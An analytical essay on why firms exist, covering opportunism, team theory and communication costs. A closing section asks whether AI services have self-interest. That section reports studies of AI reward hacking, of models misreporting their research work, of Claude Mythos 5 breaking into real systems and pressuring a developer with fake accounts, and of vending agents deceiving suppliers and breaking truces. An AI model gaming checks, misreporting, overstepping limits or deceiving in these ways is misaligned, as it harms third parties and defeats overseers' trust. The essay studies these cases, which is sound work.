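Hodgson concluded that managers should be educators as well as policemen. They should build a shared vocabulary and shared aims, which reduce misunderstanding. Supervision designed to catch cheats does little to reduce it and may make it worse, because employees who feel distrusted by their employer become less open about problems, and mistakes then take longer to discover.

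This is sensible advice for an existing company, but it does not explain why the company exists. The boss and the assistant in Hodgson's example worked for the same company, and that did not prevent the mistake. Likewise, one company may own both the orchestrator and the drafter in the contract-review system. The drafter needed the original request, which an outside supplier could have received just as easily.

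Hodgson thought it quite possible that some kinds of organisation reduce misunderstanding better than others, and that this might be a major reason firms exist. He cited the economist Birger Wernerfelt's finding that the cost of adjusting a contract is lower within an employment relationship. But he allowed that markets and networks might do as well as firms, especially among people who have dealt with each other for a long time, and he set the matter aside as a different issue.

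The central issue for Williamson's claim is whether honest people would need a common owner. Hodgson wrote that refuting his argument would require showing that miscommunication does not and cannot exist. Williamson did not need to show this, since he had already granted in 1985 that honest people make mistakes. He denied that a merger would cure those mistakes. Hodgson shows that honest people would still have to instruct, check and correct each other, which refutes the picture of perfect harmony in the 1999 passage, but he does not show that they would need a common owner to do so.

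Hodgson also excluded parties with identical aims from his argument as unrealistic. He granted that they would need only minimal governance, because they could consult each other or let one of them decide. This seems to concede too much. In the story of the document, the assistant could have made the same mistake even if she and her boss had identical aims. Consultation would not have prevented it, because she had no reason to ask what "post" meant. A difference in aims is necessary only for wilful departures, in the decision stage, and not for poor wording, misreading or unexpected results.

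### Honest people who disagree

A disagreement may continue after somebody notices it, whereas a misunderstanding usually ends. In *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm*, a review of Williamson's 1985 book, Alchian and Woodward (1988) pointed out that two people can recognise each other's goodwill and still dispute what happened, or what they would have agreed if they had foreseen it. Settling such disputes is expensive even though nobody is lying.

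The general clause commits both companies to do whatever is best for them jointly, but it does not settle honest disagreements about what that is. Suppose that adapting the document reader to the new form costs 12, and that the supplier expects this to add 24 to the service's value while the shipping company expects it to add only 6. Each has disclosed everything it knows. The clause then requires the supplier to propose the adaptation and the shipping company to oppose it. Sharing the gains in a fixed ratio doesn't help, because the companies disagree about whether there will be a gain.

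Alchian and Woodward concluded that many business arrangements usually explained as protection against dishonesty would make equal sense among honest people. For example, a clause that names an arbitrator is useful in either case. This weakens the evidence for opportunism, because a safeguard in a contract does not by itself show whether the parties were guarding against dishonesty.

Alchian and Woodward nevertheless counted honest disagreement as opportunism. This stretches the word considerably, because Williamson's definition emphasised calculated efforts to mislead. The wider meaning makes it easier to defend the claim that hierarchy would vanish without opportunism, but only because opportunism no longer has to involve dishonesty.

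Love's *On the Opportunism-Independent Theory of the Firm* collects several attempts to explain why even honest parties would integrate. According to Frank Stephen, almost any self-interested behaviour short of deceit may be enough to make the general clause fail. The honest renegotiation over the document reader is an example. Richard Langlois argued that when the future is very uncertain, partners who trust each other in almost every respect may still disagree about what they owe each other in ways that only joint ownership can resolve.

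Langlois supplies the connection that Hodgson left out: an owner can decide without first persuading anyone. Honest partners could achieve this without merging, by agreeing in advance that one of them will decide whatever the contract leaves open. But this right to decide is what Grossman and Hart meant by ownership, so the two companies would keep their separate names and legal forms while adopting much of what distinguishes a hierarchy.

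Harold Demsetz, an economist whose work Love builds on, explained why one person might direct another even if they never disagreed. Specialised knowledge is expensive to acquire, and telling others what to do is often much easier than teaching them why. In the contract-review example, a legal researcher can tell a drafter to insert a particular sentence without teaching it Swiss law. In Demsetz's words, direction "substitutes for education". But he accepted that people can also buy direction by contract where that is efficient, as when a patient follows a doctor's orders without becoming her employee.

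Demsetz also imagined a world in which everyone is honourable and nothing unexpected happens. He argued that vertical integration would still be everywhere, because any activity can be divided into ever smaller steps, and nobody sets up a separate business for each one. A baker who kneads dough and then shapes it has integrated two stages. This is true, but it shows only that some integration would survive. It does not settle whether a bakery would still own its delivery vans.

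Love's own example is a component that a factory needs urgently. A delay may be so costly that the factory prefers to make the component itself, no matter how many honest suppliers it could choose from. This justifies integration only if the factory's own workshop is less likely to be late than a supplier. That may be true if the manager can move people to the job at once, but a supplier who keeps promises could also agree to put the factory's orders first.

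### Coase's doubts and Foss's defence

According to Hodgson, Coase had concluded by 1988 that opportunism was not a general problem and did not belong in any general theory of the firm. This was consistent with his 1937 explanation of why firms exist, which did not depend on dishonesty.

The same conviction may account for part of Coase's quarrel with Benjamin Klein over Fisher Body. In the reply quoted by Organizations and Markets, Klein complained that Coase found no hold-up because he was looking for deception and fraud. Klein's definition required only that one company take advantage of a locked-in partner, so Fisher could have held up General Motors without lying. To that extent, Coase and Klein could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about whether a hold-up took place.

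Nicolai Foss, a management scholar, defended the assumption of opportunism in a 1996 *Organization Science* article against theories that explain firms by knowledge instead. These theories hold that people in a firm develop common ways of talking and solving problems, and that a manager's judgement can take the place of her subordinates'. As Love summarises Foss's position, such theories can help explain how a firm is organised and where its boundaries lie, but not why it exists. Joe Mahoney called the article persuasive in a comment on Peter Klein's post about opportunism.

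The objection has force because independent people can also share knowledge. Ten freelance translators could rent an office together, agree on a glossary, and let the most experienced one settle doubtful cases, without any of them becoming an employee. Anyone who explains firms by shared knowledge has to show what goes wrong with this arrangement. Opportunism is one answer, since one translator might learn the others' methods and then take their clients.

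But guile is not the only possible answer. An honest translator may decline to learn an honest publisher's house style for the same reason that the supplier declined to tune the document reader, because she would bear the whole cost and receive only part of the gain. The publisher can solve this by paying her while she learns, either as an employee or through an added line in her freelance contract. If she and the publisher shared their finances, she would learn the style without any special arrangement, because only the total gain and cost would matter.

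Foss's defence is therefore strongest against theories that assume a common goal and then explain the firm by shared knowledge alone. Where people are honest but want different things, their conflicting interests can explain why they need more than an informal arrangement, though this need not be a firm.

### Four cases

These arguments are easier to compare if we separate three questions: whether the parties want the same thing, whether they know the same things, and whether any of them would deceive the others. Four combinations of answers matter for the theory.

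| Case | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same goal and same information | Two sisters own a shop in common and do its accounts together | Both overlook the same thing, or neither can work out the best plan |
| Same goal and different information | An assistant wants what her boss wants, but misreads "post it" | Somebody leaves out a fact or misreads a word, and finding the mistake costs time |
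| Different goals without guile | The supplier and the shipping company show each other their figures and split the gains | The supplier invests too little, or the two companies honestly dispute what they owe |
| Guile | The shipping company pretends that the service does not meet the contract | The supplier loses its investment, or both pay for safeguards in advance |

Hodgson's remark about minimal governance fits the sisters, but not the assistant. In 1972 the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner published a formal theory of teams, which starts from people in the assistant's position, who have the same goal but different information. Williamson's 1985 traders have different goals but act without guile, and they use their general clause to try to create a common goal by fixing how they will share the gains.

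Williamson's definition of opportunism combines deceit with self-interest, but people can deceive without being self-interested. Suppose an employee thinks an instruction is immoral. If she refuses openly, she has a different goal from her boss but is not using guile, and her boss can argue with her or ask somebody else. If she falsely says she has carried it out, she is deceiving her boss without seeking anything for herself. Her boss would need the same inspections to discover this as to discover a theft, so it counts as guile.

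## What does divided work cost when everyone shares one goal?

Honest people who share a goal still have to tell one another what they know, and somebody has to work out who tells whom. Economists have studied these costs in models where, for the most part, nobody gains by misleading a colleague. Hodgson's chain from intention to action left open whether such people need a common owner or only good communication, and the models bear on that question.

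### Who should tell whom what

Marschak and Radner, in *Economic Theory of Teams*, asked how a group of people with the same interests and beliefs should collect information and share it out. In their theory, each member i of a team sees a signal yᵢ about the state of the world x and follows a rule αᵢ that turns the signal into an action. There is a single payoff ω, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions, and all members want it to be as large as possible. For any arrangement η of who sees and hears what, the best the team can do is

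Ω(η) = max E[ω(x, α₁(y₁), …, αₙ(yₙ))],

where the maximum is over all the rules the members could follow. If the arrangement costs c(η) to run, the team should choose the one with the largest Ω(η) − c(η).

Suppose the document reader in the contract-review system can see which country's law governs a contract, while the legal researcher has to choose which law to look up. Nine contracts in ten are under English law and the rest are under Swiss law. Looking up the right law is worth 100 and looking up the wrong one is worth nothing. A message telling the researcher which law applies costs 12 to write and read. The researcher could instead read the whole contract itself, which would cost 20.

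| Arrangement | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader reports nothing | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| The reader reports on every contract | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| The researcher reads every contract | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| The reader reports only Swiss contracts | 100 | 1.2 | 98.8 |

Without messages, the researcher always looks up English law and is right nine times in ten. Reporting every contract removes the mistakes but costs more than they did. It is best for the reader to report only Swiss contracts, so that silence means English law. In their survey of this literature, *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, Garicano and Prat (2011) describe the general idea as management by exception, in which people work alone in normal conditions and confer when one of them notices something abnormal. Communication is worth more when the work is harder to predict. If half the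 contracts were Swiss, never reporting would earn only 50, reporting every contract 88, and reporting only Swiss contracts 94.

Silence is informative only if both sides know the rule. Suppose the reader never reports anything and the researcher looks up English law regardless. The reader gains nothing by starting to send reports, because the researcher ignores them, and the researcher gains nothing by starting to listen, because no reports come. They stay at 90 even though they share a goal and could reach 98.8. Somebody has to change both rules together, but this takes only one conversation or one designer, and two separate companies could do it as well as two departments.

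Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, used the theory to find out how much communication a planned economy needs. They modeled each manager as a computer of limited capacity, which an engineer programs to get the most out of the whole system. One manager hands out a scarce resource, such as steel, and the others run factories. Each factory manager knows one local condition that affects how useful extra steel would be and another that affects which production method works best. The steel manager announces a price, and each factory replies with the amount it would buy.

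That reply is a single number that combines the two local facts into all the steel manager needs to know to divide up the steel. Groves and Radner proved that sending the manager full reports from every factory would do no better. Telling everyone everything would do a little better, since each factory could then work out how much steel was coming and adjust its methods. As the number of factories grows, the percentage loss from not sharing everything shrinks towards zero. The proof depends on output having a quadratic form.

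Good communication replaces common control here only because the managers already share a goal. No single price for all the factories would make the decisions that are best for the team also maximise each factory's own profit. Separate profit-seeking companies also exchange prices and orders, but they would need specially designed prices, such as quantity discounts, to make the same choices.

Another model, by the economists Dessein and Santos, considers how many tasks to give each person. As Garicano and Prat explain it, every task has local conditions that the person doing it would like to adapt to, but the work on other tasks has to match. A message announcing a change gets through with probability p. With n tasks, t of them given to each person, the best response to a change in local conditions is to adapt by only a fraction of what it calls for:

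α / (α + β(n − t)(1 − p)),

where α is the importance of adapting and β the importance of matching. Suppose four people each build one part of a machine, adapting and matching matter equally, and half of all messages get lost. Each person then adapts by 40 per cent, because the others may not hear of the change and their parts would no longer fit. Two people with two parts each would adapt by 50 per cent, and one person building all four would adapt fully. If nine messages in ten got through, the four specialists could adapt by 77 per cent. Against this, the model sets a cost that rises with the number of tasks a person handles, so it favours specialists where conditions are steady and broad jobs where they vary. This is a reason for bundling, and it applies whoever owns the parts.

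Even honest reviewers make mistakes, which cost a company money. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 80 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. In a model by Sah and Stiglitz that Garicano and Prat describe, a company can require two reviewers to approve a project one after the other, or let either approve it alone. If both must approve, 64 per cent of good projects and 9 per cent of bad ones pass. If either can approve, 96 per cent of good projects and 51 per cent of bad ones pass. The better arrangement depends on whether rejecting good projects or approving bad ones costs the company more.

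Garicano and Prat point out that team theory compares the benefits of many arrangements but takes the cost of each as given. Later models try to calculate that cost. In one of Radner's models, it is the time people spend reading. A person who takes a minute to add each figure needs four minutes for four figures. Two people can add two figures each at the same time, and then one of them adds in the other's total. They finish in three minutes but do five minutes of work between them. The extra minute of work is the cost of the hand-off.

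### A vocabulary for one unit or for two

In these examples, a message can be as exact as the sender likes. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, gave the people in their model a limited vocabulary instead. A salesman meets customers and describes their problems to an engineer, and each of them can learn only K words. They agree beforehand on a code, which divides all the possible problems into K groups and gives each group a word. When the engineer hears a word, he has to check every problem it covers. The expected cost is

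D = Σ pₖ d(nₖ),

where pₖ is how often the salesman uses word k, nₖ is the number of problems it covers, and d is the cost of searching through that many.

Suppose there are four possible problems and two words to describe them. In unit A, 85 per cent of customers have the first problem, and 5 per cent have each of the others. The best code uses one word for the first problem and the other word for the remaining three. The engineer then checks one possibility 85 per cent of the time and three otherwise, or 1.3 on average. In general, an efficient code has precise words for common events and vague words for rare ones. In unit B, 85 per cent of customers have the fourth problem, so the best code gives that problem its own word, and the engineer again makes 1.3 checks on average.

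The two units can serve more customers if they cooperate. Each salesman brings in either two customers a day or none, with equal chances, and an engineer can serve only one a day. Working separately, each engineer has a customer on half of all days, so the two units together serve one customer a day on average. If an idle engineer can take the other unit's extra customer, they serve 1.5. But each engineer must then understand both salesmen, and because an engineer can learn only two words, both units have to use the same code. In the best shared code, each word covers two problems, so each customer takes two checks instead of 1.3.

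A translator offers a way around this. The salesman in unit A describes the problem in his own code, and the translator passes it to the engineer in unit B in the other code. Each unit can keep a code close to the one that suits it, though a third of each engineer's customers now come from the other unit, and the average rises to 1.83 checks. If a customer is worth 100 and the translator costs 4 a day, the two units together earn the following amounts per day:

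| Cost of one check | Separate codes, no cooperation | Shared code | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87 | 120 | 118.5 |
| 30 | 61 | 60 | 63.5 |
| 40 | 48 | 30 | 36 |

The general model has the same pattern. A shared code is best when vague messages do little harm, separate codes without cooperation are best when they do a lot of harm, and a translator can be worth the expense when the harm is moderate. A shared code is also more attractive when cooperation brings in more customers or when the two units' customers are more alike. The model slightly overstates the translator's value because it assumes translators spend nothing working out what a word refers to.

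Crémer and colleagues showed that the salesmen should share one code, because using partly different codes, or dialects, with one engineer who understands both wastes the engineer's vocabulary. Suppose there are six possible problems. Salesman A groups them as {1,4}, {2,5}, {3,6} and salesman B as {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, so the engineer has to learn five words. If B switches to {1,4}, {2,3}, {5,6}, the engineer still learns five words, but each of B's words now covers two problems instead of three. Repeating this step leads to a single code for both salesmen. They called this result "too strong", since real engineers can learn more words than salesmen, but argued that the benefit of extra dialects falls steeply.

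They treated a shared code as a feature of an integrated firm, but their own cases show that neither requires the other. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. Air Force pilots understood "aircraft" to include helicopters and Army pilots did not, so the Army pilots did not think they were breaking the no-fly zone's rules, and the Air Force pilots did not expect to find them there. Both services were on the same side and belonged to the same armed forces. Microsoft had eighteen databases about its own staff in 1994, all with different categories.

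Four independent companies, including Northrop and Boeing, designed the B-2 bomber in the 1980s with a single database and an agreed set of rules for describing parts. This let engineers from different companies work on the design together with less coordination by a central authority. A common owner can impose a shared code, but separate companies can also agree on one. They may do so too rarely, because each considers only its own benefit from learning the code and not the benefit to the others. The rules for the B-2 also ended up very close to those that Northrop already used. Neither would be a problem for companies that cared only about their joint result.

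### Agreeing each change or following instructions

A code saves effort when the same kinds of problem keep coming up. In *On the Nature and Scope of the Firm*, Wernerfelt (1997) compared three ways for a buyer and a worker to deal with the buyer's changing needs. They can agree at the start on a price for every job she might want, negotiate each job when it comes up, or agree on a single wage, after which she gives instructions. Wernerfelt defines a firm as the last arrangement, which is employment much as Coase described it.

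The argument holds only if negotiation is costly and one negotiation covering many jobs costs less than many separate ones. In *The Adaptation Cost Theory of the Firm and the Resource-Based View* (Wernerfelt, 2024), negotiating a price list for S jobs costs S times as much as negotiating one price. The total cost of negotiating each job as it arises is the cost of one negotiation divided by r, the rate at which the parties discount the future between one change and the next. If needs change often, r is small and the total is large.

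Suppose it costs 10 to agree on one price, 60 to agree on a wage that covers forty possible jobs, and 25 to agree on a wage that covers four. Employment also wastes 20, because under a fixed wage the two sides sometimes do a job that costs more than it is worth. Let r be 0.01 when needs change often and 0.25 when they change rarely.

| Situation | Price list | Negotiating each job | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
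| Forty possible jobs, frequent changes | 400 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Four possible jobs, frequent changes | 40 | 1,000 | 45 |
| Forty possible jobs, rare changes | 400 | 40 | 80 |

Employment wins when the possible jobs are many and the changes frequent, as in a hotel that has something different to repair every morning.

Unlike the earlier models, this one contains a conflict of interest. Only the worker knows how unpleasant a job is for him, and only the buyer knows what it is worth to her, so each could exaggerate. Wernerfelt deals with this through quotas. Over a long run of jobs, the worker may object only as often as unpleasant jobs come up on average, and the buyer may insist only as often as such jobs are really valuable to her. If either exceeds the quota, they go back to negotiating every job. Two people who shared their money would have no wage to argue about, so the main saving in the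 model would disappear, leaving only the advantage of instruction that Demsetz pointed out.

Wernerfelt's model comes closest of these to justifying common control, because it explains why one person would agree to take another's orders. But the savings come from a standing agreement to do any job of a certain kind at a fixed price, which two separate companies can also sign. An office that pays a repair firm a flat monthly fee to answer every call gets most of the benefit without owning the firm.

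Wernerfelt's account of specialisation gives another reason for firms to be large. A worker who stays with one employer learns where everything is and how the employer likes things done, while a worker who sells one service to many customers becomes better at that service. A small firm usually has to choose between these advantages, but a firm large enough to need plumbing every day can hire a full-time plumber and have both. This reason holds even if there is no conflict between employer and worker, as long as there is enough work of one kind.

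### Passing hard problems upward

Learning a job also takes time, and it would be wasteful for everybody in an organisation to learn everything. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, studied how an organisation should divide knowledge when it is hard to match a problem with someone who can solve it. He found that a natural answer is a hierarchy in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest to specialists.

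Suppose ten clerks each answer ten questions a day, nine of them routine and one difficult. Training one clerk to answer the difficult ones costs the equivalent of 30 a day, so training all ten costs 300. If the firm instead trains one specialist for 30, and each clerk consults her once a day at a cost of 12 in their combined time, the total is 150. If each clerk met five difficult questions a day, the total with a specialist would be 630, and the firm would do better to train everyone. Training everyone is also better if each clerk meets only one difficult question a day but a consultation costs more than 27. Clerks should therefore refer problems to a specialist only when the problems are rare or take little time to explain.

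Matching matters because a clerk usually finds out that a question is difficult only by trying to answer it. If questions arrived labeled with the right expert, they could go straight to her, with no need for a bottom layer to sort them.

The model favours some way of passing problems on, but not necessarily inside one firm. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2005), in *Organization and Inequality in a Knowledge Economy*, pointed out that the same pattern can arise in firms or in consulting and referral markets. For example, a family doctor may refer a patient with an unusual rash to an independent skin specialist, passing a hard problem upward even though the two doctors have no common employer. The patient may have to explain the symptoms twice, which is a communication cost, but the doctors could reduce it by agreeing on a standard referral letter.

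Some evidence suggests that the gains from such arrangements are large. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers to estimate that working in hierarchies raises the industry's output by at least 30 per cent. They got this figure by fitting the theory to the data, so it depends on the theory being right. It covers the gains from more experienced lawyers extending their knowledge through other people's time, and does not isolate the benefit of their belonging to the same firm.

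### Evidence from human firms

If communication costs affect the boundaries of firms, companies should make in-house whatever is hard to explain to outsiders. Monteverde and Teece (1982) tested a theory of this kind in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, using data on US car makers. They found that General Motors and Ford were more likely to make a component themselves if it took more engineering effort to develop. They refined the existing theory to include know-how and the cost of transferring it, and concluded that the development of human skills is an important influence on firms' boundaries.

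Their explanation, however, involved hold-up as well as communication. In the passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), they wrote that a supplier who helps develop a part before production gains a first-mover advantage it can exploit. This is Williamson's fundamental transformation, with know-how as the specific investment. On this account, the car makers were protecting themselves from opportunism, or at least from hard bargaining.

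The same finding would make sense even if every supplier were perfectly cooperative. A part that needs a lot of engineering also needs a lot of explanation, and the engineers who design the rest of the car may find it easier to explain it to colleagues. Such a part is also likely to change often during development, and Wernerfelt's employment relationship has the advantage when changes are frequent. Engineering effort rises with the risk of opportunism, the need for explanation and the frequency of change, so it can't be used to determine which of them explains the finding.

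Better evidence would come from parts for which the two explanations make different predictions. A press tool that fits only one model of car exposes its owner to hold-up, but it requires little communication if any competent workshop can build it from a drawing. Another component might take months of discussion with a supplier, but create little risk of hold-up because the supplier's new skills are equally useful to other car makers. If car makers owned the first kind and bought the second, that would support Williamson, while the reverse would support the communication models.

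Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, examined a more basic assumption, that companies own successive stages of production to move goods between them. In detailed data on goods-producing industries in the United States, about half of the plants that could supply a plant further down the chain in the same company reported no shipments to it. They suggested that companies own such plants to share intangible inputs, such as managers' skills, and presented evidence consistent with this.

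If common ownership mainly protects the delivery of specialised parts, it is hard to explain why a company would own a plant that delivers nothing to its sister plants. Hold-up could still be a motive, since the company might keep the plant as a reserve in case an outside supplier became difficult. Even if companies own such plants to share intangible inputs, easier communication may not be the reason. A company may share its methods only with its own plants because explaining them to outsiders takes too long, or because outsiders might copy them and become competitors. The first reason would apply even if all companies were perfectly honest, but the second is a fear of opportunism.

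Changes in information technology provide a sharper test, though more of how firms are organised internally than of where their boundaries lie. If senior managers leave decisions to local staff only because they lack the facts, and worry that staff will misuse this freedom, then easier access to information should lead them to take more decisions themselves. The model of shared codes predicts the opposite, because staff with a common vocabulary can settle matters directly and need fewer managers to translate. Crémer and colleagues cite studies in which firms that made more use of information technology also gave ordinary workers broader responsibilities and more decisions. Another study found that chief executives had more people reporting directly to them over time, partly because companies abolished the chief operating officer's post. Crémer and colleagues conceded that these patterns do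 not prove that shared codes caused the change.

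## Do AI services lack self-interest?

The models of divided work describe AI services well only if the services gain nothing by misleading one another, as most of those models assume of colleagues. Williamson was willing to assume this of robots, but the robots of 1985, unlike AI services, did not write reports or negotiate with suppliers.

### Why a service might have nothing to gain

The shipping company could profit from a hold-up because it would still exist afterwards to use the money. Drexler argued that an AI service needs no stake in the future. He wrote that Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and that making the system more intelligent would not change that. Other writers on AI had argued that many different goals would give a capable system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler replied that this applies to goals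 that concern the future. In a task that ends within seconds, such efforts only waste computing time, and developers who train a system to be efficient tend to remove them.

The drafter in the contract-review system fits this description. It receives a clause, returns another and stops. It has no bank account and no other customers, and its next run starts with no memory of this one. If the orchestrator's instructions contain a gap, the drafter may fill it wrongly, but it would gain nothing from a better bargain.

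Several services might still act together against the company that uses them. Drexler expected collusion to be easiest among a few similar actors that deal with each other repeatedly and can all see what the others do. Designers usually have good reasons to avoid these conditions. They want several different systems to propose answers and others to criticise them, and they give each system only the facts it needs. A single critic that does not collude can then expose a bad answer. A system with fixed responses also cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's plans. The contract-review system has only some of these safeguards. Each service answers once and sees little of the others' work, but there are only a few services, and they may all be copies of one model.

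Drexler thought that perverse interactions among services would probably be routine. He also pointed out that software tends to stay in use if it provides something valuable and causes no disruption. A population of services can therefore drift towards whatever keeps them in use, although no single service aims at its own survival.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, gave an economist's version of the argument. Most people dislike work, so employers have to monitor them. The designers of an AI agent can in principle choose rewards that leave it no reason to shirk. Monitoring and enforcement would then be unnecessary, which is one reason they ask whether firms could grow much larger.

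They doubted this themselves, and wrote only that rewards can "ostensibly" be designed this way. A designer cannot write a reward that covers every situation, just as two companies cannot write a complete contract. Training also leaves the goals of modern AI systems opaque, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". People may also find AI agents harder to control and coordinate with than human colleagues.

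Eliminating shirking would remove only part of the need for monitoring. The company checks a redrafted clause to find out both whether the drafter made an effort and whether the clause is right. Even a drafter that always does its best can make mistakes, so the company would still need to check its work.

### Interests, targets and lies

A person who cheats usually wants something for himself, says something misleading and knows it is misleading. In an AI system, these need not occur together. A system could have interests of its own, or it could pursue a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what its user wants. It could misreport what it has done without intending to mislead, or it could deceive on purpose.

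In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry says that the word "goal" hides the difference between having interests and having a target. He describes the goals of evolved creatures as drives they carry into every situation, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive. He describes the goals of digital systems as narrow targets that depend on the context, and says that a language model does nothing when nobody is using it. This seems right about the drafter. But a target chosen by somebody else can also give a system reasons to mislead people, especially if the target is a year's profit rather than a single clause.

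The checker shows how a proxy objective can do harm even when the AI gains nothing from it. Suppose its builders want clean contracts, notice that good drafts lead to short error reports, and so score the checker on how few errors it reports. In a trial batch of 100 clauses, ten contain real errors. One version of the checker finds all ten and raises two false alarms, so it reports twelve errors. Another version reports only the four most glaring errors and gets a better score. Training adjusts the model towards behaviour that scores better, so it favours the second version over the first, and would favour a checker that reported nothing over both.

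The builders could improve the scoring by planting errors in the trial contracts, giving the checker 5 points for each one it finds and taking away 1 for each false alarm. If p is the probability that a suspicious clause contains an error, reporting it raises the checker's expected score when 5p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above one in six. This is much better, but the builders can only plant errors they have thought of. They may not think of a liability cap that leaves out late delivery because of a definition elsewhere in the contract, and a checker that did well in training may fail to report it.

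According to the 1978 account, the markup in Fisher Body's contract left a similar gap. Fisher's owners would have kept the extra money, but the checker keeps nothing from its score, which exists only while the builders are training or testing it.

| | What the checker does |
|---|---|
| Has an interest of its own | It passes faulty clauses so that the company will go on using it and not a rival |
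| Pursues a proxy objective | It has learned to treat doubtful clauses as acceptable, because reporting them lowered its score |
| Misreports | It writes "all clauses checked" after comparing only the headings |
| Deceives on purpose | It finds the gap in the liability cap, works out that the company would want to know, and leaves it out so that the contract looks clean |

In each case the company receives a clean report on a faulty contract, but the remedies differ. A better score may fix the second problem, and the company can deal with the third by asking the checker to quote the passages it compared. Neither remedy reliably fixes the fourth.

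In tests of programming ability, AI models commonly follow the letter of a task but not its spirit. The US standards institute NIST examined a test in which models repair known faults in published software. OpenAI's o3 sometimes downloaded the latest version of the software and read how someone else had fixed the fault. The test checked only whether the repaired program worked, so o3 could pass without showing that it could repair the fault itself.

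Such habits may carry over to other tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit flaws in programming exercises during training also misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a reproduction of this work outside the original researchers' company. Hadfield and Koh cite a related case, in which a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin. These findings weaken Drexler's argument somewhat, because training a service only on a bounded task can still change how it behaves elsewhere.

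### What models report about their own work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a better way of training other models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

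Both models then repeated almost identical training runs. Results vary by chance, so the best of many runs looks like progress even if the method does nothing. The transcripts show that both models recognised this, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions that happened to score well. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed ideas as new. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably encountered the human method in training and based its own method on it, but did not mention this either.

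Owen and Bye thought the write-ups were not directly untrue, and could not tell whether the models were cheating, confused or merely incoherent. Such omissions would count as opportunism in a human contractor. The models lacked the self-interest, since neither could spend the reward for a good result. This lack made little difference to the researchers, who still had to check every result themselves.

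Models can also do harm openly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's AI models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

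Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. The models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal their actions. This behavior was still dangerous, even though it is close to the obedience Williamson imagined, in which the models pursued someone else's aim without goals of their own.

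Their honesty is less clear, because a system can apparently misdescribe its situation without hiding its actions. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In later questioning, it was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

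Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer, who had no part in the exercise, to approve malicious code. Using fake accounts is guile in the ordinary sense.

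Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, also found deliberate deception in a simulation designed to bring it out. One model acted covertly in 11 of 20 runs and another in one of 20, while ten others did nothing covert in 200 runs. So current models can deceive on purpose, but it is much harder to say how often they do so in ordinary use.

### Agents that bargain, run shops and fix prices

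Deception is much more common when an agent's task is to make money from others. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the testing company Andon Labs gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, then scores it by its final bank balance. The balance is a proxy objective, because a real owner would also care about the law, the customers and the suppliers' goodwill.

In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each of three models ran a vending machine alone six times, then all three competed at the same location in four games. Alone, GPT-6 Sol earned an average of $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The models did not collude with each other, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms that a supplier had agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate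 shipments and had written this down as a policy.

Two months earlier, three other models had behaved much like Williamson's opportunist in a competition where they exchanged emails under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes to get better terms from suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later moved towards a similar arrangement.

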